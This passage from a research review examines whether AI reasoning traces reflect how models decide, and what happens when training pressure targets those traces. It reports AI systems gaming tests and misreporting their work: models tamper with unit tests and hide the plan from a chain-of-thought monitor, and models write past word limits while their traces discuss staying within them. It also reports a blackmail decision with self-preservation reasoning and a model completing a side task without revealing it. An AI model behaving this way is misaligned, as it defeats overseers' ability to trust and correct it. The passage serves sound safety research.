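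Macar and colleagues found that deleting a sentence can also mislead because the model may express the same idea again later, so they kept resampling until the idea was gone from the whole trace. Removing sentences about self-preservation took one to four rounds and barely affected the decision, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had more effect on the decision. A reward that penalised talk of self-preservation might therefore remove the most alarming text and leave the behaviour unchanged.

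They also used sampling to study unmentioned hints in the distilled 14-billion-parameter model. They selected 40 questions on which a hint giving a professor's opinion had swayed the model and, for each question, one trace that never mentioned the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, supplied the first few sentences of the trace, and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the trace they supplied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

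The hint seems to bias many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back over earlier work. With a hint, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often. This is good evidence that the written steps carry the hint's influence in these cases. It is also a problem for step-by-step grading, because each sentence may look acceptable on its own.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

Resampling measures the total effect of a sentence, including effects that pass through later sentences. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer, and measured how much the model's token probabilities changed in each later sentence. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it computes the next one.

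Blocking attention showed how the model corrected itself in the binary-digits problem. The sentence where the model decides to check its 20-bit answer strongly affects the sentences where it later notices a conflict with 19 and explains the error. An annotator could guess these links from the text, but blocking attention tests whether the model uses them.

The results agreed weakly with resampling. The two measures correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the measures capture different effects. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking part of a model's own text gives it unfamiliar input, so this test is open to the same objection as handwritten edits.

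They also measured, without intervening, which sentences receive unusually high attention. Certain attention heads, the separate units that compute attention, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones used for planning, checking or reconsidering. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random ones. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied this measure to a distilled 7-billion-parameter model and likewise found many planning and self-reflective sentences among the influential ones. But a sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it receives, which makes these scores harder to interpret.

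### Answers that exist before the model writes them

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which option a model would eventually choose, using only activations from the first part of its trace. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and compared the probes with two other methods. In one, they interrupted the model and forced it to answer. In the other, a separate model read the partial trace and reported whether the trace had reached an answer.

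On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, long before the reader could identify an answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence in one option stayed at or above 90% throughout. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

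The result was different on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where all three methods began near chance and improved together as the trace went on. To compare the two sets, Boppana and colleagues calculated how much faster or slower the probe's accuracy rose than the reader's. A value near zero means the text and the internal values gained information at about the same rate.

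| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so an early prediction alone doesn't prove that the later text has no effect on the answer. The forced answers are stronger evidence, because the model itself could usually give its final answer after only a little text. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident preserved 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens.

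So step rewards are likely to affect the answer most on problems that are hard for the model. On easy ones, a PRM may be grading text written after the model has decided on its answer. But even on MMLU, some of the reasoning was genuine. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were about twice as common per step in traces where the probe was less confident. Bogdan and colleagues also found these sentences to be among the most influential.

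### Steering a decision or a habit

Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it writes, to test whether an internal pattern has an effect. The vector is often the average of the activations in examples with a behaviour minus the average in examples without it.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how models decide whether to call an external tool. A simple probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the model along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. When the decision changed, the written reasoning often justified the new one rather than opposing it.

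In those examples, the text followed a decision the researchers had imposed. A PRM that reads only the trace could find nothing wrong with it. But the wide range shows that an early decision is often not final. Steering can also push activations into states the model would never reach by itself.

Researchers can also steer reasoning habits. Bogdan and colleagues cite work by Constantin Venhoff and others that found directions in the activations for planning and backtracking. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) uses steering to lengthen or shorten the reasoning. Its probes also identified which step a model had reached, mostly with over 85% accuracy, even when the text contained no step labels. With open weights, a researcher can make a model backtrack more often and see whether its answers improve, without first training a PRM to reward backtracking.

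### Supervising the activations

If the text is an incomplete record of the reasoning, a developer could score the activations instead. Some of this work aims to label steps with less computation. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains probes to find the step where a trace goes wrong, without sampling continuations once the probe is in use. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) takes a similar approach to identifying how important a step is.

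Other work uses activations as a reward. *Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards correct attempts for having similar activations at a chosen position. Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, trained a small reward model that takes in activations and attention patterns and gives each trace a single score. It learned to score correct attempts above incorrect ones at the same question, and to score real attention patterns above scrambled ones. During reinforcement learning, they added this score, relative to the group's average, to the usual advantage. These are their results with GRPO, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems:

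| Model and measure | Outcome reward only | With the activation score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy | 33.4% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, at least one of eight attempts right | 52.6% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, average accuracy | 45.5% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, at least one of eight attempts right | 61.7% | 65.1% |

The larger model became more likely to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but a typical attempt was hardly more accurate. Gains this small could also come from tuning, as Singh and colleagues showed for step rewards. Han and colleagues' method learns from final answers and doesn't score individual steps, although they call it a process reward model. But among correct attempts, its scores correlated with another model's ratings of reasoning quality, at 0.40 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger.

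Han and colleagues argue that a reward based on text is inadequate because different internal computations can produce the same text. They prove that, in a long enough sequence, two different attention patterns can give identical outputs. But everything the model computes from those outputs is then identical too, so the proof doesn't show a difference that could affect the answer. They present no case in which a model wrote correct steps but reached its answer in a different way.

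There is indirect evidence that this happens. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that models often run several lines of computation in parallel while they write out their reasoning. It also describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the written steps with placeholders and could still recover the missing steps from the model's deeper layers. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) goes further and argues that the reasoning takes place mainly in the activations, though it concedes that some of the experiments it relies on compared methods that used unequal computing power. The strongest version of this claim is hard to reconcile with the resampling results, which show that changing a single written sentence can change the answer.

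## What can distilled reasoning models stand in for?

Some of the experiments on written steps used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Strictly, their results describe this student model, not its teacher, R1. Researchers often settle for a student because the teacher is closed or too expensive to experiment on. How much they can learn about the teacher this way depends on what distillation passes on to the student.

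### How a student learns from traces

To distil reasoning, a developer collects a teacher's traces and answers to many questions, then fine-tunes the student to predict that text token by token. For a text of *T* tokens, training reduces

*loss* = −[log π(*y*<sub>1</sub>) + log π(*y*<sub>2</sub>) + … + log π(*y<sub>T</sub>*)],

where π(*y<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token after reading the question and everything before that token. Suppose the teacher's solution to the bakery problem begins "4 × 12 = 46. Wait, that's 48." If the student gives "46" a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.9 to the loss, and training makes the student more likely to write it. The student learns the mistake along with the correction.

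Unlike a model trained with reinforcement learning, a distilled model trained only to imitate its teacher never learns from its own failed attempts, though its developer can add reinforcement learning afterwards.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation and reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning alone almost always gave higher accuracy than distillation alone. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy, but the paper tested this combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

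Combining distillation with reinforcement learning works because the two methods improve different things. Javaheri and colleagues measured pass@*k*, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. Distillation raised pass@*k* more than reinforcement learning did when *k* was large. In a hypothetical case, reinforcement learning produces a model that always solves one of two problems and never solves the other, while distillation produces one that solves each problem 40% of the time. The first model is more accurate, at 50% versus 40%, but with 16 attempts at each problem, it still solves only one, while the second almost certainly solves both. Reinforcement learning can then improve the second model on both problems, since it needs at least one correct attempt to reward.

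### The DeepSeek-R1 students and s1

DeepSeek's distilled models include Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen models on about 800,000 samples it had curated using R1 and did not train them with reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled model of the same size beat it on every benchmark, the reverse of what Javaheri and colleagues usually found. The strength of the teacher probably explains much of the difference. DeepSeek's students imitated one of the strongest open-weight models of the time, whereas most of the students in the other study imitated a 14-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's comparison also didn't hold total compute equal, because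 distillation required training R1 first.

In February 2025, researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington showed that a student model could improve with far less data. According to BGR's *This AI is as good as ChatGPT o1* (2025), they collected 1,000 questions with reasoning and responses from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental. They used these to train s1, a 32-billion-parameter model built on Qwen, in under 30 minutes for about $50 of computing. It outperformed o1-preview by 27% on competition mathematics. Inserting the word "wait" into its reasoning also helped it reach more accurate answers.

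A thousand examples are too few to teach a model competition mathematics. The Qwen model presumably had most of the knowledge already and learned from the examples to reason at length. The $50 cost excludes what Google and Alibaba had spent on the teacher and the base model. Researchers could not repeat s1 the same way with a current Gemini model because Google no longer discloses the full trace.

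Distillation from closed models has apparently continued on a much larger scale. In October 2026, The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* cited unnamed sources who claimed that new DeepSeek and Kimi models had relied heavily on Astra's outputs. Neither developer immediately responded, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

Researchers have also looked for signs of distillation by giving open-weight models 90 questions along with the first few words of a closed model's reasoning. For certain prompts, Kimi K3 continued with text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* A DeepSeek model and Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers said that their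 work "cannot causally establish distillation". Still, an open-weight model chosen as an example of reinforcement learning may have been partly distilled from a closed one.

### OpenAI's test of traces against summaries

In November 2026, OpenAI published an internal experiment on how much more a student model learns from exact reasoning traces than from what customers can see. The teacher was an "Astra-class" model working on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI fine-tuned two students from the same pretrained model, one on the teacher's final responses, tool interactions and reasoning summaries, and the other on the exact reasoning traces. Both students then received a small amount of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

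OpenAI tested the students on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI also varied the students' budget, a weighted count of the tokens they could generate during the test. The scores below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

| Benchmark and stage of training | Budget in tokens | Student given summaries | Student given exact traces |
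|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, after fine-tuning | Largest tested | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after fine-tuning | Largest tested | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

After fine-tuning, the student given exact traces generally performed better than the other student. After reinforcement learning, according to OKDIARIO, it led only at the largest inference budget, and the other student did better at smaller ones. Asianet Newsable reports more broadly that the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets".

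One possible reason for the reversal is that exact traces teach a student model to reason at length, so it runs out of tokens on a small budget. Competitors in a contest run by the chip company Nvidia had this problem. The company's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* notes that long traces could contain the right logic and still fail because they ran out of tokens.

OpenAI concluded that protecting its models' reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The results at the largest budget support this, and an attacker with a hard target would presumably use a large budget. But reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than exact traces did, raising the summary student's score on SEC-bench Pro by 29.1 points, compared with a final advantage of 7.8 points for exact traces. OpenAI used a single student model and says it will continue testing with other students and training methods.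 It also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and outsiders can't rerun the experiment without the teacher's traces.

A public study of smaller models found no lasting advantage from training on full reasoning traces. Javaheri and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on either an open teacher's full traces or traces that another model had reconstructed from summaries. The reconstructed traces gave worse results after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning closed the gap almost completely on the harder mathematics problems. The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. The study covered only small models working on mathematics problems, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's result on long cybersecurity tasks.

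It does show that a student can gain about as much accuracy from text the teacher never wrote, so a student that scores as well as its teacher may still reason differently.

### What a student copies

Students seem to learn a good deal from the form of a trace. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) removed the self-talk from traces and reordered their intermediate conclusions, while keeping the information. A human reader could still follow the argument, but the changes consistently disrupted distillation into students of different sizes.

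Distilled models copy the form of their teacher's reasoning, which makes them useful for building step labellers and testing PRMs. Models distilled from R1 produce long traces that go back over earlier work, unlike the tidy solutions in ProcessBench. A researcher can generate thousands of these traces cheaply and check, for example, whether a PRM penalises a model for an attempt it later abandons. The researcher can then label a few hundred of R1's own traces to see whether the PRM works on them too, which isn't possible with a closed teacher.

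A student's mistakes are a less reliable guide to the teacher's. A small model may fail at arithmetic that a large one finds easy, and developers often clean the traces before training. In the Nvidia contest, more than 5,000 participants tried to improve the same 30-billion-parameter model, and the strongest entrants checked their training traces and repaired or rejected the flawed ones. This makes sense if the aim is accuracy, but testing a PRM on such a student will rarely show how it handles the errors that the developer removed, which the teacher still makes.

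Copied habits can also depend on context. Fine-tuning on another model's outputs sometimes lowers a student's performance, and the LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* investigates why. In one experiment, the student trained on an even mix of two kinds of examples, labelled mode A and mode B, and its performance fell only when the prompt specified mode B. The post concludes that the student had learned habits specific to that context and kept its general abilities. Anyone studying a student's reasoning should therefore try several prompts, including the format used in training.

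### Traits that nobody can see in the data

A student may even inherit traits that no reader of the training data could detect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats. They called this subliminal learning and found that it depended on the teacher and student starting from the same weights.

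The distilled models released with R1 do not meet this condition, because DeepSeek built R1 on its own base model and the distilled models on Qwen and Llama. The condition is easier to meet when a developer trains a model on text from an earlier version of the same model.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights *W*<sub>0</sub> and learns a small addition to them:

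*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + (α/*r*)*BA*.

Here *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices, α sets the size of the change, and the rank *r* limits how complex the change can be. In one experiment, the trait was a love of wolves. Wolves came up in 8.9% of the Qwen student's answers before fine-tuning. Afterward, they came up in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights.

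The effect also depended on the prompt. The rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. When the team tested it without that prompt, the student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning.

This explanation may not cover closed models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI does not disclose the fine-tuning method it uses there, so Nief and colleagues studied only open-weight models.

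The worry for process supervision is that a grader who checks every step would find nothing wrong with a sequence of valid numbers. But these experiments concern favourite animals, trees and bands, so they are only indirect evidence about reasoning habits. A research group can reduce the risk by choosing a student from a different model family or by training all of the student's weights. Training all the weights costs more, and many small groups use LoRA to save money. The Nvidia contest allowed only LoRA entries, with a maximum rank of 32, which is within the range where Nief and colleagues found strong effects.

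### Training pressures that the student never faced

DeepSeek released models distilled from R1 in the hope that they would help researchers understand how models come to reason at length. The distilled models are useful for studying how such reasoning works once a model has it, but they are weak evidence about how rewards shaped R1, because they learned to imitate R1's text without receiving the rewards.

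DeepSeek trained R1 with rewards for right answers, formatting and consistent language. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes a helpfulness reward that applied only to the final summary and a harmlessness reward that applied to the whole response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. If R1's traces avoid a subject, the harmlessness reward may be the cause. A student trained on those traces avoids the subject because the traces do, so experiments on the student can't identify which reward was responsible.

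The same problem affects experiments that train a student with a process reward. Suppose a researcher penalises the word "wait" and the student stops using it without losing accuracy. That may be because many of its "waits" were imitation and served no purpose. In the teacher, reinforcement learning may have favoured the word because attempts that included it succeeded more often. The same penalty could then make the teacher less accurate, or teach it to recheck its work using different words. The experiment is valid for the student, but it would be risky to assume that the teacher would respond the same way.

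The distinction between students and teachers is not absolute, because teachers can also be trained partly by imitation. Javaheri and colleagues describe R1 as the product of three cycles of imitation and reinforcement learning, in which each round of reinforcement learning produced better text for the next round of imitation.

A student that also receives reinforcement learning has faced some of the same pressures, but its teacher's traces may matter less afterwards. In one experiment, Javaheri and colleagues used antidistillation sampling, which alters a teacher's traces so that students learn less from them. Low and mild levels of alteration reduced a student's accuracy after fine-tuning but made almost no difference after reinforcement learning. Such a student may be more useful for studying the training method but less useful for studying its particular teacher.

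Javaheri and colleagues compared distillation and reinforcement learning by how often the resulting models solved problems. This does not show whether the two methods produce equally faithful reasoning or similar rates of wrong steps. The experiments in the previous section don't settle this either, because Bogdan and colleagues resampled sentences from a distilled model, while Boppana and colleagues used probes on R1 itself.

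A fairer comparison would be to train one copy of a base model by reinforcement learning and another by distillation, then give both the same hint test and count the wrong steps in their correct solutions. Javaheri and colleagues have published most of their code, including the code a university group would need to train such pairs at up to 3 billion parameters.

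## What happens when training rewards the written reasoning itself?

Reinforcement learning acts directly on the trace if the reward depends on a grader's assessment of it. A PRM used in training is such a grader, and so is a monitor whose alarms reduce the model's reward. In March 2025, OpenAI reported the results of adding such a monitor to the training of one of its own reasoning models.

### A penalty for planning to cheat

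In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues describe training a model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini on programming tasks. The model received a partly finished code repository and had to make all the unit tests pass. It alternated between writing reasoning and taking actions, such as opening or editing a file. It could pass by writing working code or by tampering with the tests.

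The model sometimes cheated, and its traces often included open references to this, such as "Let's hack". Two of its methods worked in nearly all the training environments until the team noticed and fixed the bugs. The team used a simple prompt to set up GPT-4o as a monitor of the model's traces, actions and final outputs, and it flagged the cheating. A monitor that received only the actions was far less effective.

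The team then used a monitor in training, lowering an attempt's reward if its trace triggered an alarm. In these runs, the monitor saw only the trace. The table shows hypothetical rewards, with one point for passing the tests and one point deducted for an alarm.

| Attempt | Tests pass? | Alarm? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | Yes | No | 1 |
| Tries honestly and fails | No | No | 0 |
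| Cheats and mentions it | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | Yes | No | 1 |

Cheating without mentioning it earns as much as solving the task. On tasks that the model can't yet solve, nothing else earns any reward.

The model trained with the penalty cheated less often than one trained without it, and it completed more tasks honestly. But the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. OpenAI plotted these rates in its announcement but didn't give exact figures.

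In one example, the model trained without the penalty wrote that it would make the software skip every test, and did so. The model trained with the penalty wrote a long analysis of a possible bug, then replaced a test's check with a line that does nothing. The only clue to this in its trace was a brief remark near the end about adapting the test to the code's behaviour.

OpenAI notes that this kind of cheating was possible only because the monitor couldn't see the model's actions. A monitor that saw the edited test would probably have flagged it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the penalty changes the trace than of how easily a model could evade a full monitoring system.

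OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on reasoning traces. It found that light pressure could make models more capable and better behaved, but warned that developers would struggle to tell when a model had started to hide its intent.

### Correct steps and bad thoughts

Two years earlier, OpenAI had said that one safety benefit of process supervision is that it rewards reasoning humans endorse. The two positions are compatible only if rewarding a correct step differs in some important way from penalising a suspicious one.

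In mathematics, the written reasoning usually still matches what the model does, because the reward for the step and the reward for the answer favour the same text. A model that writes "4 × 12 = 48" scores better with a process reward model and is also more likely to reach the correct answer, $56. In the cheating experiment, the rewards conflicted because the model earned reward for tampering but lost reward for mentioning it, so it did best when its text no longer matched its actions. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites a study by Kaufmann and colleagues in which this kind of conflict led to obfuscated traces.

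It also matters whether the model needs the written reasoning to complete the task. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* (2025) cites earlier work in which models did not seem to hide chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning that they had to write out. A model can delete a test without working anything out first, so it loses little by leaving the plan unwritten, but it can't so easily skip the calculation in a hard problem.

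Step rewards could still make raw traces less informative. A raw trace contains guesses and abandoned attempts, and a PRM that penalizes every wrong step rewards the model for leaving them out. On easy questions, where Boppana and colleagues could often read the answer from the activations at the start of the trace, the model might do this without losing accuracy. The written steps would then all be correct, but a reader would learn less about how the model reached its answer.

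OpenAI did not test rewards for correct steps, so its result applies directly only to punishing bad thoughts. It is still a warning for PRMs, especially in tasks where the model can earn the outcome reward by doing something the step grader would mark down. This is more likely in programming and office work than in school mathematics.

### Graders that saw the traces by accident

After this experiment, OpenAI kept a policy of not grading traces when it trained reasoning models. In 2026, it disclosed that a new automated system had found breaches of this policy in the training of released models. The graders, language models whose scores feed into the reward, had access to the traces in some of the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models. GPT-5.5 was not affected.

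OpenAI shared an early draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, which responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that a technical error gave reward code access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood gives the 8% figure for all three models, but Anthropic's report gives it only for Mythos Preview.

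Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents. A separate error exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. For Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training on traces at all.

Redwood thinks that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so a random sample of 100 would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries. The same check would miss an error 99% of the time if it affected only 0.01% of episodes. For large-scale testing, Redwood suggests changing only the trace in an attempt and seeing whether the reward changes.

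In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. Even specialists could not tell from outside whether that was true, because the evidence was in reward code they couldn't see. OpenAI's own disclosure came later.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one of its tests, a model has to complete a side task without revealing it. Among attempts with long traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error could have caused this increase, or Mythos Preview could simply be more capable. More reassuringly, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase in another test did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems, which suggests that it wasn't encoding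 information in the exact wording.

### How much harm the grading did

OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability, for two reasons. Access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards, and a score for how much a reader can learn from the traces stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

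Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. He judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models, because it rules out a large, obvious effect.

A small effect is harder to rule out. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the trace agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If the two graders without access disagree 3% of the time, as the reviewer thinks plausible, the comparison could not detect another 1% of disagreement caused by the trace.

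The monitorability score could also miss a narrow change. The reviewer imagines that in 0.1% of the affected attempts, the model writes that it wants to gain power, and that the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. During training, the model stops writing about such goals, but nothing else in its traces changes, so the score stays the same. OpenAI staff told him that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

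He estimates a roughly 3% chance that the grading suppressed concerning statements of this kind. Even if it did, he expects the traces would usually still reveal an attempt to do damage. But OpenAI could have missed evidence that the model had such goals, and later models trained partly on that model's outputs could also learn to omit such statements.

OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions to the post before publishing it, but several of its claims still rest on evidence that it didn't share. He finds the post very reasonable if the missing evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumes that OpenAI selected what to report.

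### How a weak effect could add up

The reviewer's main worry is that a weak effect could matter over a very long training run. He assumes that the pressure on the trace adds up in proportion:

*equivalent attempts* = *N* × *s* × *f*,

where *N* is the number of attempts in the run, *s* is the share that the affected grader scored, and *f* is the share of those in which seeing the trace changed the reward. The result is the number of attempts that would change the trace as much if the whole reward depended on it. Simple reinforcement-learning theory predicts this for small learning rates, and the reviewer knows of no strong evidence against it, though he thinks that frontier developers probably know much more.

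In the power-seeking example, *s* is 1.5% and *f* is 0.1%, so the equivalent is 0.0015% of the run. The review gives 0.015%, ten times as much, which would be correct if *f* were 1%, the value it uses in a footnote.

Whether 0.0015% is a little or a lot depends on *N*, but OpenAI withheld the scale of the training as commercially sensitive. The reviewer calls the scale the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post, and guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens.

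OpenAI tried to address this concern with experiments that deliberately applied training pressure to reasoning traces. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model, and the pressure was not enough to change the properties OpenAI measured. The reviewer found this evidence compelling for those properties, which included how confident a trace sounds. He was less sure about rare admissions of bad intent, which might change much faster or slower under pressure, and he asked OpenAI to test for them.

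### Changing the trace by rewarding the output

Not grading the trace doesn't fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* applied penalties only to what Qwen models wrote after their reasoning, and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Task | What the penalty targeted in the output | What happened to the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a puzzle whose answer the model can reliably get only by reading the script that checks it | Mentions of the script or of reading it | Fewer mentions of taking the answer from the script, though the model still nearly always submitted the right one |
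| Answer a question using a hint | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint |
| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | The derivative written out in full | The written-out derivative disappeared |

The researchers agreed with a reader that the polynomial result isn't an example of concealment. A model can factor a derivative without expanding it first, so the penalty may have changed the model's method as well as its written reasoning.

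They describe two causes. The same weights produce both the trace and the output, so training the output to look safe can make the trace look safe too. The other cause is that a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely, so ordinary reinforcement learning rewards both. If *R* is the task reward, *P* the penalty on the output, *c* the trace and *o* the output, the update is proportional to

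(*R* − *P*) × [∇ log π(*c*) + ∇ log π(*o* | *c*)].

Each ∇ term is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that text more likely. The penalty multiplies the trace's term even though no grader read the trace. One remedy, reward targeting, removes it from that term:

*R* ∇ log π(*c*) + (*R* − *P*) ∇ log π(*o* | *c*).

The other remedy uses two models that don't share weights, one to write the trace and one to write the output. Together, the remedies worked well on the puzzle and polynomial tasks. On the hint task, they preserved the mentions of the hint, but the training reward fell to nearly zero.

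Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that ordinary training on outputs has shaped Claude's traces more than the accidental exposure did. His reason is that Claude doesn't sharply separate its reasoning from its output and sometimes reasons in the output. Anthropic points to another indirect influence. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and some models in that chain had been under pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

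Yan and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model with a reward that contradicted the instructions, and trained control models with the correct reward. They did not penalize the appearance of the written reasoning.

| Task | What the faulty reward favoured | Hacking by control models | Hacking by models with the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
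| Compare two equally good responses | Preferring the one from Gemini | 0% | 93–100% |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 11–15% | 59–67% |

A monitor that read the instructions and the trace flagged only 18% of the hacking on average. In the first task, the models wrote up to three times the word limit, while their traces were mostly about staying within it.

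This training did not reward concealment. The models learned to do what earned reward, and in their traces they kept discussing what the prompt asked for. An uninformative trace is therefore weak evidence that a model is hiding something, or that anyone trained it on its trace. Uninformative traces are also a problem for step labelling, because an annotator could approve every sentence about the word limit.

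Yan and Hewitt's remedy was to tell the model what the reward favoured. They showed a language model attempts that had earned different rewards, asked it to propose descriptions of the reward, and put the most useful description in the training prompts. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The coding models wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution".

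Other routine training choices may also affect whether a model's reasoning traces match its behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told open models about weaknesses in a programming environment and asked the models not to exploit them, but they learned to do so anyway. The traces matched the behaviour in a run without a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting point, but not in a run with one. One possible explanation is that the original model would rarely write openly about breaking an instruction, so the penalty discouraged honest traces, but two runs are too few to establish the cause.

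### Rewards that make traces more useful

Some kinds of pressure on the trace seem to help. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models to increase the mutual information between trace and output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

*I*(trace; output) = *H*(output) − *H*(output | trace),

where *H* is the uncertainty, or entropy. If a model cheats on half its attempts and the trace gives no sign of which, reading the trace does not reduce the uncertainty about cheating. If the trace always shows whether the model will cheat, reading it removes that uncertainty completely.

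The team applied this objective to three models whose traces earlier training had made less informative, in one case by optimising against a monitor. It restored most or all of the lost monitorability, and also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models with undamaged traces. The objective doesn't reward innocent-looking text, so a model gains nothing by leaving out its intention to cheat.

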